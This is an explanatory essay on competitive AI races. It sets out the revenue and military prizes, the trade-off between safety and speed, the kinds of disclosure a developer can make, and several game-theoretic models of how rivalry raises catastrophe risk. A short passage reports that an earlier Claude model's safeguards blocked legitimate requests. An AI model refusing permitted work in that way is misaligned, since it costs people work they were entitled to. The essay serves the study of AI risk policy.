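# Competitive Races in AI Development and the Incentive to Expose the Public to Risk

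## The race, the prize and who carries the risk

An AI race is a contest in which companies, laboratories or states each try to build a powerful artificial intelligence system before the others. Each competitor decides how much care to take, and taking care can slow it down. A company that cuts a month of testing may reach the market a month sooner. If its system then does serious harm, most of the people who suffer will have had no part in the decision. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and the textbook example is smoke from a factory chimney.

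In an AI race, the leader is the competitor with the most capable systems, and a laggard is any competitor behind it. In the formal models, a disaster is a failure of the winning system that harms all the competitors and the public. Nobody knows how likely a disaster is, but the arguments about racing require only that the chance depends on how carefully people work.

### Why competitors want to be first

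The most obvious prize is revenue. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and $10 billion for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $107 billion, including a simultaneous private placement. Pejic thinks more cash usually means a better model in this industry because the computing infrastructure is so expensive. If so, a company that is ahead this year can use its money to stay ahead next year.

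Goldman Sachs expected Anthropic to earn $636 billion a year by 2030, according to a report in The Economist relayed by Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов* ("Battle of the AI giants"). Goldman led the share sale, so it had an incentive to be optimistic. William Blair, a bank with no part in the sale, expected $414 billion. OpenAI has told its investors to expect $446 billion for itself. The same report gives a reason to doubt that an early lead will decide the race. In 2025 OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue, but within a year Anthropic was ahead.

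For states, the prize is partly military. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts fear superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile, and so neutralise the adversary's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect spies to erode any advantage before its owner can use it.

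Software agents already do much of the engineering inside AI companies, and if each generation of systems helps build the next one faster, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. Rendall and colleagues treat this feedback, often called an intelligence explosion, as possible and uncertain. It matters because it affects what modellers call decisiveness, or how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. Commercial leads in AI have so far changed hands quickly, but this feedback might make a lead last longer.

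The systems that would deliver the largest of these prizes do not exist yet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six current models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. But competitors act on what they expect, and some expect a great deal. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, a system that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks.

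### What care costs

Rendall and colleagues hold that building such a system without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building a safe one. Developers therefore face a safety-performance trade-off, in which they can put effort into making a system safer or into finishing it sooner or making it more capable.

A developer that holds a finished model back for testing earns nothing from it in the meantime. Staff and computing power used to study failures are also unavailable for the next model. Restricting who can buy a model reduces sales too. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, only to customers it has approved, so it loses sales to the buyers it turns away, at least for now.

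Safeguards also misfire and block people who mean no harm. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than the previous version, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Users of the older version evidently lost some legitimate work for the sake of safety. Anthropic also reports that the new model did as well as its recent ones, or better, on most measures of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its makers intend. If both of the company's claims hold, better engineering recovered much of that lost work without giving up safety. The trade-off between safety and usefulness is therefore not fixed, and a developer faces it in earnest only after the easy improvements have run out.

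*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls race dynamics a "risk amplifier", something that makes every other danger from AI more likely or more severe, because competition pushes developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately.

### One gamble, two judgements

An example with invented numbers shows why a competitor and a member of the public can disagree about the same gamble without either being mistaken. Companies A and B start level. If both work carefully, each has a 50% chance of winning the race, and the winner's system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If A skips some of its tests while B stays careful, A's chance of winning rises to 70%, and the chance that its system causes a disaster if it wins rises to 10%.

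The first case is a bystander who would gain equally from a safe system built by A or by B. If both companies are careful, the risk of disaster is 2%. If A hurries, the risk rises to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2%, or 7.6%. The bystander gets nothing in return for the extra 5.6 percentage points, because it makes no difference to her which company wins.

It makes a difference to A. How bad a competitor thinks a rival's success would be is its enmity, which runs from 0 (no worse than its own success) to 1 (as bad as disaster). Score A's own safe success as 1, disaster as 0 and B's safe success as 1 − *e*, where *e* is A's enmity. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives the value to A of each course:

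- careful: 0.49 + 0.49(1 − *e*) = 0.98 − 0.49*e*
- hurried: 0.63 + 0.294(1 − *e*) = 0.924 − 0.294*e*

With no enmity, A agrees with the bystander and takes care, because care is worth 0.98 to it and hurrying 0.924. Once *e* passes about 0.29, hurrying is worth more. At full enmity, hurrying is worth 0.63 and care 0.49, so A hurries even though it knows that this nearly quadruples the risk of disaster. Better information about the danger would not change its mind, because its calculation already includes the danger.

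Competitors can have enmity without hating each other. For a company, enmity may be only the profit that goes to somebody else. A government may dread living under a rival's power, and its enmity can then be high. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind an adversary.

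The example understates how far A's interests differ from the public's, because it scores disaster as zero for everybody, as if the company and the public had the same amount to lose. A company can lose no more than it has, but in a disaster the public could lose far more than any company is worth. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival firms that lose all their future profits in a disaster, but nothing else. They remark that firms would find it easier to hold back if they counted any of society's losses as their own. Private and public stakes therefore differ in two ways: the winner does not share its prize with the public, and it does not bear the public's losses from a disaster.

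Unlike the bystander in this example, real bystanders may have a stake in the race. An American who fears a Chinese victory has some enmity of her own. A patient waiting for a cure may want speed, and the example leaves out the harm done by delay. Anthropic has been added to an MSCI index of large companies, so anyone with savings in a fund that tracks the index owns a small share of the prize. These people might accept somewhat more risk than the pure bystander would, but not necessarily as much as the competitor does, and nobody has asked them how much they would accept.

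### Three things a developer can disclose

If the public carries a risk it did not choose, one obvious remedy is to make developers publish more, but different kinds of information can have opposite effects on a race.

Capability disclosure means publishing how advanced a competitor's systems are. A carmaker does it when it advertises a top speed, and AI companies do it constantly because it helps them sell. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed a score 5.5 percentage points above Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks, while its rival's covered 113. The same month, OpenAI made a rarer kind of disclosure when it published a chart of its internal measure of how well its models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. Parekh (2026),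 in *AI*, notes that the chart includes an unreleased model ahead of anything the public can use.

Hazard disclosure means publishing what harm a system could do and how likely that harm is. A carmaker, for example, would disclose that its brakes overheat on long descents and how often they fail. PYMNTS reported that GPT-6 Cyber discovered 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. That finding comes close to hazard disclosure, because attackers could use the same skill as defenders, but it is also excellent advertising for the system's capability.

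Conduct disclosure means publishing which precautions a developer took or skipped, and what incidents followed. Here the carmaker would admit that it skipped the winter tests and that two prototypes crashed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* contains an example that reflects well on the developer. Outside evaluators, including the AI Security Institute (a British government body) and the research organisation METR, tested Fable 5.2 before its release. Companies have more reason to announce the precautions they took than the ones they skipped.

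The effects differ because the information reaches different people. News of a rival's capability may push a lagging developer to speed up. It may also encourage restraint: Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, since a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. News of a hazard may frighten competitors, or it may convince a general that the system is worth having. It can also be an information hazard, true information whose spread raises the chance of harm, if it shows an attacker what to try. News of bad conduct gives customers, courts and regulators grounds to act, though they may not. The developer learns nothing from its own announcement in any of these cases, so any pressure on it has to come from other people's reactions.

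### Who is racing, and who is behind

At the end of 2026, three American companies lead the race. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, with 65 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta and SpaceX also sell models. Chinese developers include Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), from the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 12 large models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November.

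Whether a company is behind may be as much a matter of belief as of fact, because the order depends on the test. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a different benchmark, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues built around chip design, finance and other fields where they expect AI to matter most (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Public rankings also leave out whatever a company has not released, so competitors are partly guessing about each other.

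It is even harder to judge how far China is behind. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap in scores at about 3%, the smallest on record. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow so closely behind American ones. The 3% and the six to seven months may well describe the same gap, but they give very different impressions of its size.

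Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that impressions of the race drive policy. A competitor that wrongly believes it is behind will still act as if it is. Pacing means holding the growth of capability to the speed at which safety work advances, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the American lead over China limits how much pacing democracies can do. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Rendall and colleagues go further. Judging by China's public behaviour, they doubt that it is racing towards superintelligence at all, though they think it might start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

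The main views of AI racing differ on two questions. The first is how a developer that has fallen behind will act. It may take risks with safety because careful work will not win, or it may ease off because even taking risks would not close the gap. The second is whether disclosure deters risk-taking, since a developer may already know the danger and have decided that the prize is worth it.

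## The view that a race lowers safety for everyone in it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known argument that racing makes AI developers less careful. It first appeared as a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. In the paper's model, a team with no rivals would take every precaution, but a team with rivals skips some because it might otherwise lose to a team that takes fewer.

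### A race in which safety costs speed

Suppose that *n* teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which covers everything that makes it fast apart from skipping precautions. A team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum µ, independently of the other teams' capabilities. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

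The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Like company A in the earlier example, each team assigns a value of 1 to its own success, 1 − *e* to a rival's success, and 0 to a disaster. All the teams have the same enmity *e*. The losers' systems do no harm because the race is over.

The maximum µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Skipping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that extra point rarely turns a weak team into a winner. If µ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions will beat even the most skilled team that takes all of them.

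Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its safety a little because the others had cut theirs.

In the simplest case no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to it in 2013, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams are then in the same position, so they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now imagine that one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

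- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The winner's system works with probability *s* whoever builds it, and a working system is worth *e* more to the team that owns it. The gain is therefore ε*se*/µ.
- If the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, its system is now more dangerous by ε. The cost is therefore ε/*n*.

The team keeps cutting precautions until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. Setting the two equal gives *s* = µ/(*en*), and a disaster risk of 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

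Two teams with full enmity and µ = 1 would settle at a safety of 0.5. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise one team's chance of winning from 50% to 51%. The extra percentage point would add 0.005 to its expected payoff, because its system would fail half the time it won. The cut would also subtract 0.005, because the team wins half the time and its system would then be one percentage point more likely to fail. Neither team therefore has a reason to change its safety level, even though the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster.

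### What changes when teams know where they stand

Next, let each team learn its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. Suppose that each team's safety is some fraction *k* of its capability, so that its score is (1 − *k*)*x*. A cut of ε then does as much for a team's chances as an extra ε/(1 − *k*) of capability. The team wins if all *n* − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (*x*/µ)^(*n*−1), and each extra unit of capability raises that chance by a fraction (*n* − 1)/*x*. Balancing gain against cost as before gives *ke*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*, and so

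*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams choose less safety. With two teams and full enmity, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety of 0.2, and a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8. But the weaker team still loses, by 0.2 to 0.8, and in this case the strongest team always wins. The recklessness of the weak is therefore harmless unless all the teams are weak, so that even the best of them has cut a great deal.

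On average, the strongest of *n* teams has a capability of *n*µ/(*n* + 1). If µ is below *en* − *e* + 1, the risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)). For larger µ, the strongest teams take every precaution, and the risk is (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*).

In the final case, every team knows every team's capability. The strongest team wins again, but it now knows exactly how much safety it can keep without being overtaken. Suppose that it leads the second team by 0.3 and that enmity is full. If it chose a safety of 0.4, the second team could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.1. That would leave the second team about a 10% chance of success, but at full enmity it would prefer those odds to a rival's win. If the leader chooses 0.3 instead, the second team could win only by giving up all its precautions, and it would gain nothing by doing so. So the leader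 chooses 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

For any lead Δ smaller than *e*, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*. The average lead is µ/(*n* + 1), which gives a risk of 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)). When µ exceeds *e*, the lead can be long enough for the leader to be completely safe, and the formula gains a further term, (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*). The second team never wins in this case, so its own precautions don't affect the risk, which depends on how closely it follows the leader.

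Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
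| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Lower enmity and a higher µ each reduce the risk in all three cases. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and they describe this result as an information hazard, though later work has qualified it. Even in their own model, moving from private to public knowledge does not always raise the risk. In the fourth row, where skill counts for little and enmity is moderate, publishing everyone's capability lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to share what they know in races like that one and to keep it private where skill counts for a lot or enmity is high.

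More teams usually mean more danger, but the last two rows contain an exception. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, going from two teams to five reduces the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the same change more than doubles the risk, because a larger field is more likely to contain a close second.

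µ depends mostly on the technology, and Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could do much to change it except by steering research towards methods that reward risk-taking less. They were more hopeful about reducing enmity, for example by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

In this model, a team's lowest possible payoff is zero, the value of a disaster, and someone always builds the AI. The model therefore cannot show whether the competitors would have been better off without a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses that question. Each firm in its model splits limited resources between speed, which improves the firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

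In one model, when a fixed pool of industry resources is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, the technology arrives sooner, and doom is more likely once it arrives. Hurrying only saves time for a firm alone in the market, but it also gives a firm with nine rivals a better chance at a prize that one of them would otherwise win.

Below a critical market size, a firm can also expect to benefit from building the technology. Above it, competition makes the technology so dangerous that reaching it has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose the prize is worth 1, losing the race 0 and doom −2, and any winner's system has a 40% chance of causing doom. Winning is then worth 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2. If a firm drops out and its rival wins, the firm can expect −0.8, because doom would affect it too. Two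 evenly matched firms can each expect −0.5 from racing, so each prefers racing to dropping out, though both would have been better off if neither had started. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the researchers' school, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar result. In what it calls the "suicide region", firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. Greater danger makes this region larger, partly because it turns more projects into losing ones. This is troubling because firms would still deploy those projects. The paper's remedies are legal liability for the developer, which makes unsafe deployment more expensive, and sharing the prize, which makes winning less important.

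Bueno de Mesquita thinks the argument helps explain why executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. A firm that wants to slow down, but not alone, has a selfish reason to want a rule that slows everyone. The companies' behavior fits this explanation, but it also fits others, such as a wish to look responsible or to burden smaller rivals with rules.

The critical size also matters for policy, because it determines whether giving each firm more resources raises or lowers the risk of doom. Extra resources always bring the technology sooner, but according to UChicago Harris's account, they can also make development safer when there are few firms, because each can then put more into both speed and safety. Limiting everyone's access to computing power could therefore make development less safe in a market with two or three developers. Dziuda favours limiting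 the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. She and her co-authors also see merit in a cautious government project, which could induce private firms to be more careful.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

In these models a developer hurries partly because it wants the prize and partly because other people bear much of the risk. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three laboratories during a "takeoff period". This period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future value of all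 three.

Going slower helps in this model because safety researchers have longer to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive. Gan measures the benefit by how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. A laboratory accepts another month only if the benefit clears a hurdle. If a common rule set the same research share for everyone so as to maximise the laboratories' joint value, the hurdle would be 0.25% a month. A racing laboratory's hurdle is about 8.3%, and it has three parts:

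- 0.25% is ordinary discounting, because money that arrives later is worth less.
- 0.50% comes from the externality. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it wants three times as much benefit before it will wait.
- 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize, because a month's delay hands an advantage to the rivals.

The racing hurdle is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ is the decisiveness of the race. Gan's κ is 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize against a given rival by 2.5.

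With these numbers, the racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule they would take 69 months and run a 6% risk. If Gan removes the contest first and leaves the externality, the risk falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the two risks. If Gan removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

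Even the 65% depends on untested assumptions. Gan did not observe how strongly laboratories respond to the prize. The model assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and Gan chose κ to produce that result, so the 7.5% is the remainder after the other two parts are counted. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Below about 12%, discounting and the externality are enough to make laboratories race that hard without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for catastrophe, though those figures do not assume a takeoff at full speed and so should be lower than the model's. The qualitative finding that both forces together produce far more speed than either would alone holds up best.

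In Gan's model, if one laboratory alone cut its capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals would slow down from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if the same restraint bound every laboratory. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, however, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up if the prize is small compared with what a laboratory would be worth anyway.

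The heads of six companies signed the most recent attempt at collective restraint, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits but does not limit the speed of development. Gan estimates that even if audits pushed every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25%, the laboratories would respond by spending 75% of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Sharing research would lower the risk more. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This goes much further than telling rivals how capable a system is, which raised the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Gan concedes that real releases come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals would read them too.

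### If any competitor can cause the disaster

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's system can do harm. In Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, any competitor's system can. Every competitor ends up with a system and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the system stronger, but if even one competitor loosens them past some unknown point, the resulting catastrophe destroys everyone.

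If the least careful competitor sets the level of danger for everyone, extra care by the others protects nobody and only reduces their chance of winning. They therefore relax their restrictions to match. All the competitors end up at the same level of safety, and the one that most wants to win determines how high that level can be. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the 72 are probably too far behind to matter. But if one whose leaders dismiss safety concerns became a serious contender, Polborn's argument implies that the careful programmes would relax their restrictions too.

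Polborn's other main result is that, contrary to the usual view of crowded races, two competitors are the worst case and adding more makes each of them less reckless, provided that none values winning more than it fears catastrophe. With many rivals, relaxing safety slightly is unlikely to decide who wins, but the loss from a catastrophe is just as large. Suppose that the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. At a moderate level of decisiveness, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two competitors and 4.5% with five. If the race is ten times as decisive, the figures are 42% and 32%. These figures describe the safest equilibrium. Total recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because nobody gains by being the only careful competitor. If the race is decisive enough, it is the only equilibrium, however little the competitors value winning.

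Polborn is also a co-author of the 2026 paper in which more firms make the race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because the models differ. In the earlier model, the only drawback of restrictions is a weaker system, and an extra competitor brings its own system. In the later one, firms must draw the resources for safety from a fixed pool, so each firm's share shrinks as more firms enter. In Gan's model, each laboratory keeps its own computing power, and the risk rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. If each new laboratory also adds its own danger, individual laboratories can slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculated.

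In all of the models, one developer is safer than two, but the effect of adding more developers varies between models. The real race, with three companies in the lead and several more in pursuit, is already in the range where the results differ. The case for reducing the number of competitors is therefore much weaker than the case for reducing the gains from winning, which lowers the danger in every model.

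### One winner, one choice and the price of safety

The assumption of a single winner is the easiest to relax. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold their systems to millions of people while trading the lead, so second place is evidently worth something. In Gan's model, a head start makes a laboratory more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it, and the laboratories still race. The risk does depend on how decisive a lead is, which κ measures. Halving κ reduces the share of computing power that laboratories spend on capability research from 50% to 8%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. Doubling κ raises the risk to 81%.

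Timing is a harder problem because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions only once, and so do the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues', as Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), points out. Real developers watch each other for years, and can respond to a rival's caution or haste with their own and learn from its mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models competing firms that decide when to deploy. If being first brings a large advantage, they deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait for a rival to find out whether the technology is safe, which it could not do in a model where everyone moves once. Too few firms then deploy.

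*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that each unit of precaution reduces a developer's speed by one unit, but the easy improvements that developers can make first slow them down less.

Slower development is not always safer. In Gan's model, it helps only because safety researchers use the extra time. If they learned nothing, delay would only add months of living with dangerous systems, and laboratories would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. The companion paper cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who argue that faster technological progress can lower the total risk if standing still is also dangerous.

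*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which adapts Armstrong and colleagues' model to study a promise by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profits, points out that in these models every firm gets zero in a disaster, so all suffer equally. This assumption fits the end of the world but not a data breach or a failed medical product, where the responsible firm would lose customers and face lawsuits while its rivals picked up the business. Firms have more reason to avoid such accidents than the model allows, so the argument is strongest for the largest disasters, which no competitor would survive.

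Some critics think competitors misjudge their incentives to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing sacrifices some safety for advantage, but denies that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that states overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If this is right, restraint may be in a competitor's own interest even without an agreement, but governments that believe the opposite could still race each other.

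## The view that developers just behind the leader take the greatest risks

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, weaker teams take fewer precautions, but once each team knows its own capability, the strongest always wins, so the others' recklessness does no harm. The outcome can differ when luck matters more. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper marked as preliminary, models a contest between two states in which the laggard may win. The laggard's behaviour depends on its enmity towards the leader and on how well its existing technology works. It waits if it can accept losing or if its technology is too poor to give it a real chance. It is dangerous if it strongly fears losing and is close enough to win by cutting corners.

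### Deploying now or waiting to learn

Each state in the model has a knowledge level from 1 to 3. In every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level. Both states can see both levels, and each decides whether to deploy the technology now or wait to understand it better. A state at level 2 can deploy either the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only one version, which it doesn't understand well.

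Two versions may differ in their rules of use as well as their design. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without first reaching him. This made both a quick response and an accidental nuclear war more likely.

An attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster or do neither, in which case the race continues. More powerful versions are more likely to win. The risk of disaster is highest when a state deploys at the limit of its knowledge, and lower when it deploys one level below that limit. At level 3 the technology always works and never causes a disaster, so both states have a reason to wait. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1. This is the scale used in the earlier examples, with 1 subtracted from every payoff.

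Suppose both states are at level 2. If both wait, each has an even chance of mastering the technology first, so each expects to lose *e*/2. Deploying the weaker version removes that expected loss if the attempt settles the race, but brings a loss of 1 if it ends in disaster. Waiting is therefore better when *e* times the chance that an attempt settles the race is less than twice the risk of disaster. In one of the paper's examples, the weaker version has a 1% risk of disaster. If it settles the race in 13% of attempts, both states will wait when enmity (*e*) is below about 0.15.

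A state at level 1 that faces a leader at level 2 has no safer version to fall back on. Stafford and colleagues find three patterns:

- If enmity is very low, neither state deploys before it has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.
- If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology rarely works, the laggard waits. The leader waits too or deploys the weaker version. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version, so the risk rises.
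- If enmity is high and the laggard's technology works fairly well, the laggard deploys at once, at full risk. If it catches up first, it can get the same performance more safely, so the risk falls.

In the third pattern, a race between evenly matched competitors is safer than an unequal one. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite when everyone's capability was public, because a close second forced the leader to give up precautions. The results differ because, in the later model, a state that catches up gains understanding as well as speed, and can use that understanding to take less risk.

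The pattern depends on which state is behind. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with an American weapon, but Russia might. In the model, both states also know exactly how far apart they are, but real states may not. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and so raise the risk.

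The third pattern is certain to hold only in part of the model's range. In that part, the weaker version carries little risk, the strongest carries a moderate risk, and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly enough. Numerical calculations show a similar pattern over a much wider range. The third pattern also holds if a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and if even level 3 carries some risk. With three states, a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the older technology works well. A single leader with two laggards is safest when either is low. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

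All these comparisons use the safest equilibrium. Rivals who fail to coordinate on it could do worse.

### A laggard's arithmetic

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers that do not come from the paper, shows why being slightly behind can be worse than being level or far behind. A developer wins with probability *p*₀ if it is careful and *p*₁ if it is careless. If it wins carelessly, its system causes a disaster with probability *d*. Its rival is careful, and the rival's system is safe. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a rival's win 1 − *e* and a disaster 0. The two courses are then worth:

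- careful: 1 − *e* + *ep*₀
- careless: 1 − *e* + *p*₁(*e* − *d*)

The developer cuts corners when *d* is below *e*(1 − *p*₀/*p*₁). With enmity of 0.8, this gives:

| Position | Chance of winning if careful | Chance if careless | Highest *d* it will accept | Most it can add to the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 50% | 60% | 13% | 8% |
| Just behind | 10% | 40% | 60% | 24% |
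| Far behind | 1% | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |

The developer that is level with its rival would have won five sixths of the races it wins when careless anyway, so carelessness mostly endangers prizes it would have had without it. The developer just behind will accept a great deal of danger, because it would have lost three quarters of the races it wins when careless if it had been careful.

The developer far behind is almost as reckless, but it wins so rarely that this hardly matters. It probably won't compete, because staying in the race is worth at most 0.016 to it, even if carelessness were safe. A cost of 0.02 would make it quit. The developer just behind would stay in at a cost of up to 0.20, even if its careless system had a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

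Being behind makes a developer reckless only if cutting corners also improves its chances by a large proportion. In the example, if carelessness raised the second developer's chance only from 10% to 12%, it would accept a danger of 13%, the same as the level developer. Whether cutting corners helps that much in AI is an open question. A laggard that spent little on safety research would gain little speed by diverting all of that spending, though it might gain more by skipping months of testing.

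### Gambling and giving up in older models

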